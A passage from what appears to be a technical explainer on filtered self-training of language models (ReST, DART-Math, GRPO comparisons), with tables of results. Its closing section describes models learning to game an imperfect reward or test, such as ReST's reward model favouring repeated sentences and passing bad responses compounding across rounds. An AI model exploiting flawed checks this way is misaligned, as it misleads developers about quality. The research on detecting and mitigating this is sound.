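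Scores were scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the thresholds came from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Even the lowest threshold was above the average score of the data. A higher threshold leaves better but fewer examples. Because language models quickly overfit small datasets, each Improve step continued training the previous model at a lower learning rate.

For German-to-English translation, a Grow step drew 100 translations of each source sentence. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

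| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on human translations | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Training on unfiltered samples added only 1 point, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the filter. ReST didn't change the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps sampling from the model as it changes, lowered the score by nearly 8 points.

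Gulcehre and colleagues noticed that a single threshold can leave harder sentences with no training data. Setting a separate percentile threshold for each sentence gave generally similar translation results, with little further gain above the 90th percentile. Almost any sentence has a decent translation among 100 samples, whereas a hard mathematics problem may have no correct solution among that many.

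*Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST to a pass/fail score and one filtering step per round. *ReST-RL* (2025) has the model write new endings for the beginnings of accepted responses, then trains on those endings with reinforcement learning rather than on the accepted responses themselves.

### Easy prompts fill the training set

Suppose a developer draws 100 responses to each of two prompts, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.01. The first prompt contributes about 50 examples and the second about 1. There is a 37% chance that the second contributes none.

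*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this skew in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set. Its makers had sampled new answers to the problems in MATH and kept the correct ones. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels had the most problems but only 10.5% of the new answers, and 51.1% of the problems at that level had no new answer.

Drawing more samples doesn't remove the skew toward easy problems. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), a small model answered each of 100 counting problems 192 times. About a third of the problems were hard, but they accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 distinct correct answers (7.5%). Five problems had no correct answers.

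The skew can also grow from round to round, because the model trains more on prompts with more examples and so improves more on them. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) described this for text models. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) then tracked it over five rounds in models that answer questions about images. Prompts that the model always got right took up a growing share of the training set, displacing those it got right a quarter of the time. Answers to the hardest problems also became 56.5% shorter, and by the fifth round they were the shortest of all, at 136 tokens. Drawing 16 responses per prompt instead of 4 raised accuracy by 3.89 points in the first round, but this advantage had disappeared by the fifth.

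### What the remedies cost

The table compares several ways of sampling for the two prompts above.

| Method | Draws, p = 0.5 | Examples, p = 0.5 | Draws, p = 0.01 | Examples, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 draws each | 100 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Up to 100 draws, stopping at 4 examples | 8 | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| Draw until 4 examples | 8 | 4 | 400 | 4 |
| Draw until 40 examples | 80 | 40 | 4,000 | 40 |
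| 2 draws, then 10, then 100, until a batch succeeds | 4.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 1 |

A limit per prompt saves draws on easy prompts but doesn't produce more passing responses on hard ones. Drawing until k responses pass balances the set but takes k/p draws on average, so it needs a cap for the same reasons as threshold sampling. The last row follows the method in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), which resamples only the problems that have no correct answer yet, with a larger budget each time. This method uses about as many draws as the first method on the hard prompt and less than a twentieth as many on the easy one.

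Weighting takes no extra draws. The developer can count the hard prompt's single example 50 times, but the model then sees the same text over and over and may memorize it. A weight also can't help a prompt that has no examples.

Tong and colleagues tested two versions of drawing responses until k of them pass. One collected 40 correct answers to every problem, and the other collected up to 192, in proportion to the problem's difficulty. With a cap of 2,048 draws per problem, the first version reached its target on over 90% of the problems and took about 5 million draws in total. The second needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million draws to reach its targets on the same share of problems. The experiments aimed for over 95% and used about 150 million draws, equivalent to 160 days on one A100 GPU. Tong and colleagues suspect that stopping at 85% or 90% would have made little difference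 to the trained models.

With about 590,000 examples in each training set, Llama3-8B scored 39.7% on MATH after ordinary filtering, 45.3% when every problem had the same number of examples, and 46.6% when hard problems had more. Averaged over six benchmarks, the last two methods gained 3.5 and 4.5 points over ordinary filtering. The gains were only about 1 point for Llama3-70B and for a model that had already seen a lot of mathematics. Guaranteeing one correct answer per problem didn't help much on MATH, so hard problems seem to need several examples each.

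Guo and colleagues compared remedies that use fewer resources. They sampled eight answers per problem in each round. The figures are average accuracies on three test sets after five rounds of training Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 31.2% before training.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every correct answer | 41.0% |
| At most 4 correct answers per problem | 41.8% |
| Correct answers repeated until each problem has 8 | 42.8% |
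| One extra draw for each wrong answer | 42.5% |
| New endings for correct answers to hard problems | 42.3% |

Repetition did as well as the methods that need new samples. One reason may be that one extra draw per wrong answer is not many. At p = 0.01, it adds about 8 draws, which yield 0.08 examples on average. With the limit of 4, discarding up to half of a problem's correct answers did no harm and perhaps helped slightly, which is relevant to the choice between keeping every response that passes and keeping one per prompt.

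### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

Filtering trains only on the responses that pass, whereas most reinforcement learning methods also train on those that fail. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common one, draws a group of responses to a prompt and weights each by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If 1 response in 8 is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If 7 are correct, each gets 0.38, so the weights of the correct responses also total 2.65. With filtering, the easier prompt would count seven times as much as the harder one. If all eight responses are right or all are wrong, the prompt provides no training signal for GRPO.

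Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that filtering can come close to GRPO in accuracy. In each iteration, they had the current model generate four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, then trained it on the correct ones. An improved version limited the size of each update and corrected for small changes in the model since it had generated the answers. The table gives average accuracies on three sets of mathematics problems.

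| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Filtering | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Filtering, improved version | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The improved version learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. By then its entropy, which measures how varied the model's token choices are, had dropped sharply. A model that keeps writing the same kind of solution has fewer chances to find a better one. Xiong and colleagues think that training on failures helps GRPO keep the model's choices varied.

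Wrong answers weren't always useful, though. In a simpler reinforcement learning method that gives each one a reward of −1, dropping the prompts that the model never answered correctly improved training more than any other change tested. Filtering and GRPO both drop these prompts automatically.

Chaudhry's comparison was much less favorable to filtering. It gave filtering and GRPO the same 100 counting problems and the same budget of 19,200 sampled responses, but searched over training settings only for filtering. On problems of mixed difficulty, accuracy was 67.3% before training, 69.6% after filtering and 78.8% after GRPO. Nearly all of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, where it raised accuracy from 29.0% to 58.0%. None of the filtered models exceeded 30% on those problems.

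Xiong and colleagues drew new samples from the current model at every iteration, with about 860,000 problems to choose from, while Chaudhry drew samples once from the base model. In a further test on 73 of the problems, three rounds of filtering, each with new samples, reached 70.1%, compared with 66.9% for one round and 77.8% for GRPO. Repeated sampling closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO, but the 3.2-point gain isn't much larger than the 2.3-point difference in results between machines. Chaudhry also set no limit on examples per problem, and suggests that a limit might have narrowed the gap, since the hard problems supplied so few examples.

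Neither method enlarged the set of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts each, the base model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. Training mostly raised p on problems where p was already above zero.

Reinforcement learning after filtered fine-tuning doesn't necessarily improve accuracy further. In *PhysProver* (2026), a study of proving theorems in physics, following filtered fine-tuning with GRPO on the same prompts left overall accuracy unchanged at 35.6%.

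### False positives in the training set

When a bad response passes the filter, the model learns from it as if it were good. Accepted responses are more likely to be bad on hard prompts, because fewer of the sampled responses are good. Suppose a developer applies the earlier test, which passes 90% of good responses and 5% of bad ones, to an easy prompt where 50% of responses are good and a hard prompt where 1% are. If the developer samples 100 responses to each prompt, about 14% of the accepted examples are bad. If the developer instead balances the set by collecting 40 accepted examples for each prompt, the bad share rises to 45%, because about 34 of the 40 examples for the hard prompt are bad. Balancing therefore requires a much more reliable test than ordinary filtering does.

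Lucky guesses have the same effect. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random passes a quarter of the time, each time with reasoning that doesn't support its choice. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, but they didn't check the reasoning. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) modified ReST to reduce the problem. The modified method first finds sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn good rewards, then picks the best response that follows one of them.

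Repeating the selection with the same score doesn't remove a consistent error. If a tenth of the responses are good, a third of those that this test accepts are bad. A model that fits this training set perfectly writes bad responses that pass the test a third of the time, compared with 4.5% for the base model. If the test always gives the same response the same verdict, all of the new model's responses pass, including the bad third, and a second round changes nothing. If the verdicts vary at random, a second round catches many of the errors.

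Raising the threshold each round can further loosen the limit on hidden harms. If each of two rounds accepts the top tenth of the current model's responses, and the model fits both sets perfectly, some responses become 100 times as likely as under the original model. The limit on hidden harms also becomes 100 times as high, even though neither round looks strict on its own.

ReST showed signs of this problem. Its reward model sometimes gave a translation a higher score when a sentence was repeated, and it became less reliable as the trained model moved away from the original. Human raters preferred every ReST variant to supervised training, but they ranked the variants differently than the reward model did. They rated one Grow step best, although a second step raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting new human ratings between Grow steps and retraining the reward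 model on them. Guo and colleagues started each round from the base model's weights. This keeps earlier training from accumulating in the weights, but the new examples still come from a model that learned the old errors.
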